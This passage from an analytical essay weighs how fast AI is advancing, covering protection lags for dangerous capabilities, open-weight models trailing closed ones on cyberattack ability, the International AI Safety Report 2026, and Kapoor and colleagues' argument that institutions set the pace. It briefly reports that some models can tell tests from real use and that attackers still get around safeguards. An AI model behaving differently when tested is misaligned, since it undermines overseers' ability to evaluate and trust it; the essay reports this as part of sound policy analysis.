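1. the date when a model first shows the capability
2. the date when a protection against it passes a test by someone other than its maker
3. the date when the capability appears in a model whose use the developer can't control.

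The protection lag is the time between the first and second dates. The third date is a deadline because a company can refuse dangerous requests or watch for misuse while it runs the model on its own computers, but not once people can download the model and change it.

Epoch AI has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. If software companies need nine months to find and fix the flaws that a new closed model can exploit, attackers have two to three months in which a similarly capable model is freely available and the flaws are still open.

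The same delay in protections is more dangerous when AI improves faster. Suppose protections always arrive six months late. When the best models gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, defenders were preparing for models 3 points behind the best. At 14 points a year, that gap is 7 points. A backlog can also build up. If a new capability needs attention every four months and a team takes six months on each, the team will have dealt with four of the six capabilities after two years.

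Existing evidence on whether the pace is alarming is indirect. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave once people are using it, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Developers have improved their safeguards, but attackers still find ways around them.

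These findings support the claim that testing has fallen behind. They don't establish how far behind it is or whether the gap is growing, which would require measuring protection lags the same way over several years. The evidence on these two questions is the weakest part of the evidence on pace, and it matters most to the case for alarm.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out an opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's November forecast. They agree that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they dispute that its effects will arrive at the same speed. They argue that AI can change institutions such as hospitals and courts only as fast as people learn to use it and organisations rearrange their work.

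Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether a person takes AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, which is why they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people take the obstacles seriously but not the power. They treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

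Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast claims that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic replies that AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle, but think the sceptic should also ask whether regulators and researchers can make them faster without making them less safe, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

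In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed most cases in real hospitals.

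Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI is close to automating AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the usual tests, which have answers a program can check, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first open-ended test, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is important because one result can't show whether AI is catching up.

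Evidence from software supports the view that AI's effects spread slowly. Programmers who adopted AI tools wrote 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases. However, the growth in AI companies' revenue shows that customers can adopt a useful product very quickly. These findings can both be true because a company can buy AI quickly but takes years to reorganise around it.

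Two objections are harder to answer. The first is that AI research happens inside a few companies that can change their own working methods in weeks. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not delay a feedback loop inside Anthropic or OpenAI. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic has already sped up. Chip shortages and the time needed for experiments might delay that loop, but those are not the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues stress.

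The second objection is that institutions hold back benefits more than harms. A new drug needs a trial and a regulator's approval, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs neither. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected defence. But institutions have to build that resilience. If they change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, they will also be slow to defend themselves, which makes fast progress more worrying.

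### Opinion, and how much risk to accept

Surveys and petitions show what people think about AI, not how fast it is advancing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

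Petitions are weaker evidence even of opinion, because only supporters sign. A later statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. Concern may have grown, or the later campaign may have reached more people.

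Measurements cannot settle how much risk to accept, so opinion matters in that decision. The 2023 letter asks for safety rules that make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal trials. Someone can accept every figure about the pace of AI and still think this standard too strict, because delay also does harm. If AI would bring a useful medicine two years sooner, a two-year pause would leave patients without it for that time.

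Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI is going to surpass the best researchers in 2027, it is urgent to pause or slow development. That conclusion depends not only on the date but also on a factual claim about safety research, that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and on a judgement that the danger outweighs the harm from waiting. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, but they put more weight on preparing society for it than on slowing it down.

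To find the real disagreement, it helps to ask what each side would do if the other were right about the speed. Someone who would want a pause even if AI took until 2050 to surpass its makers, or who would oppose one even if AI were certain to do so next year, is not really arguing about pace.
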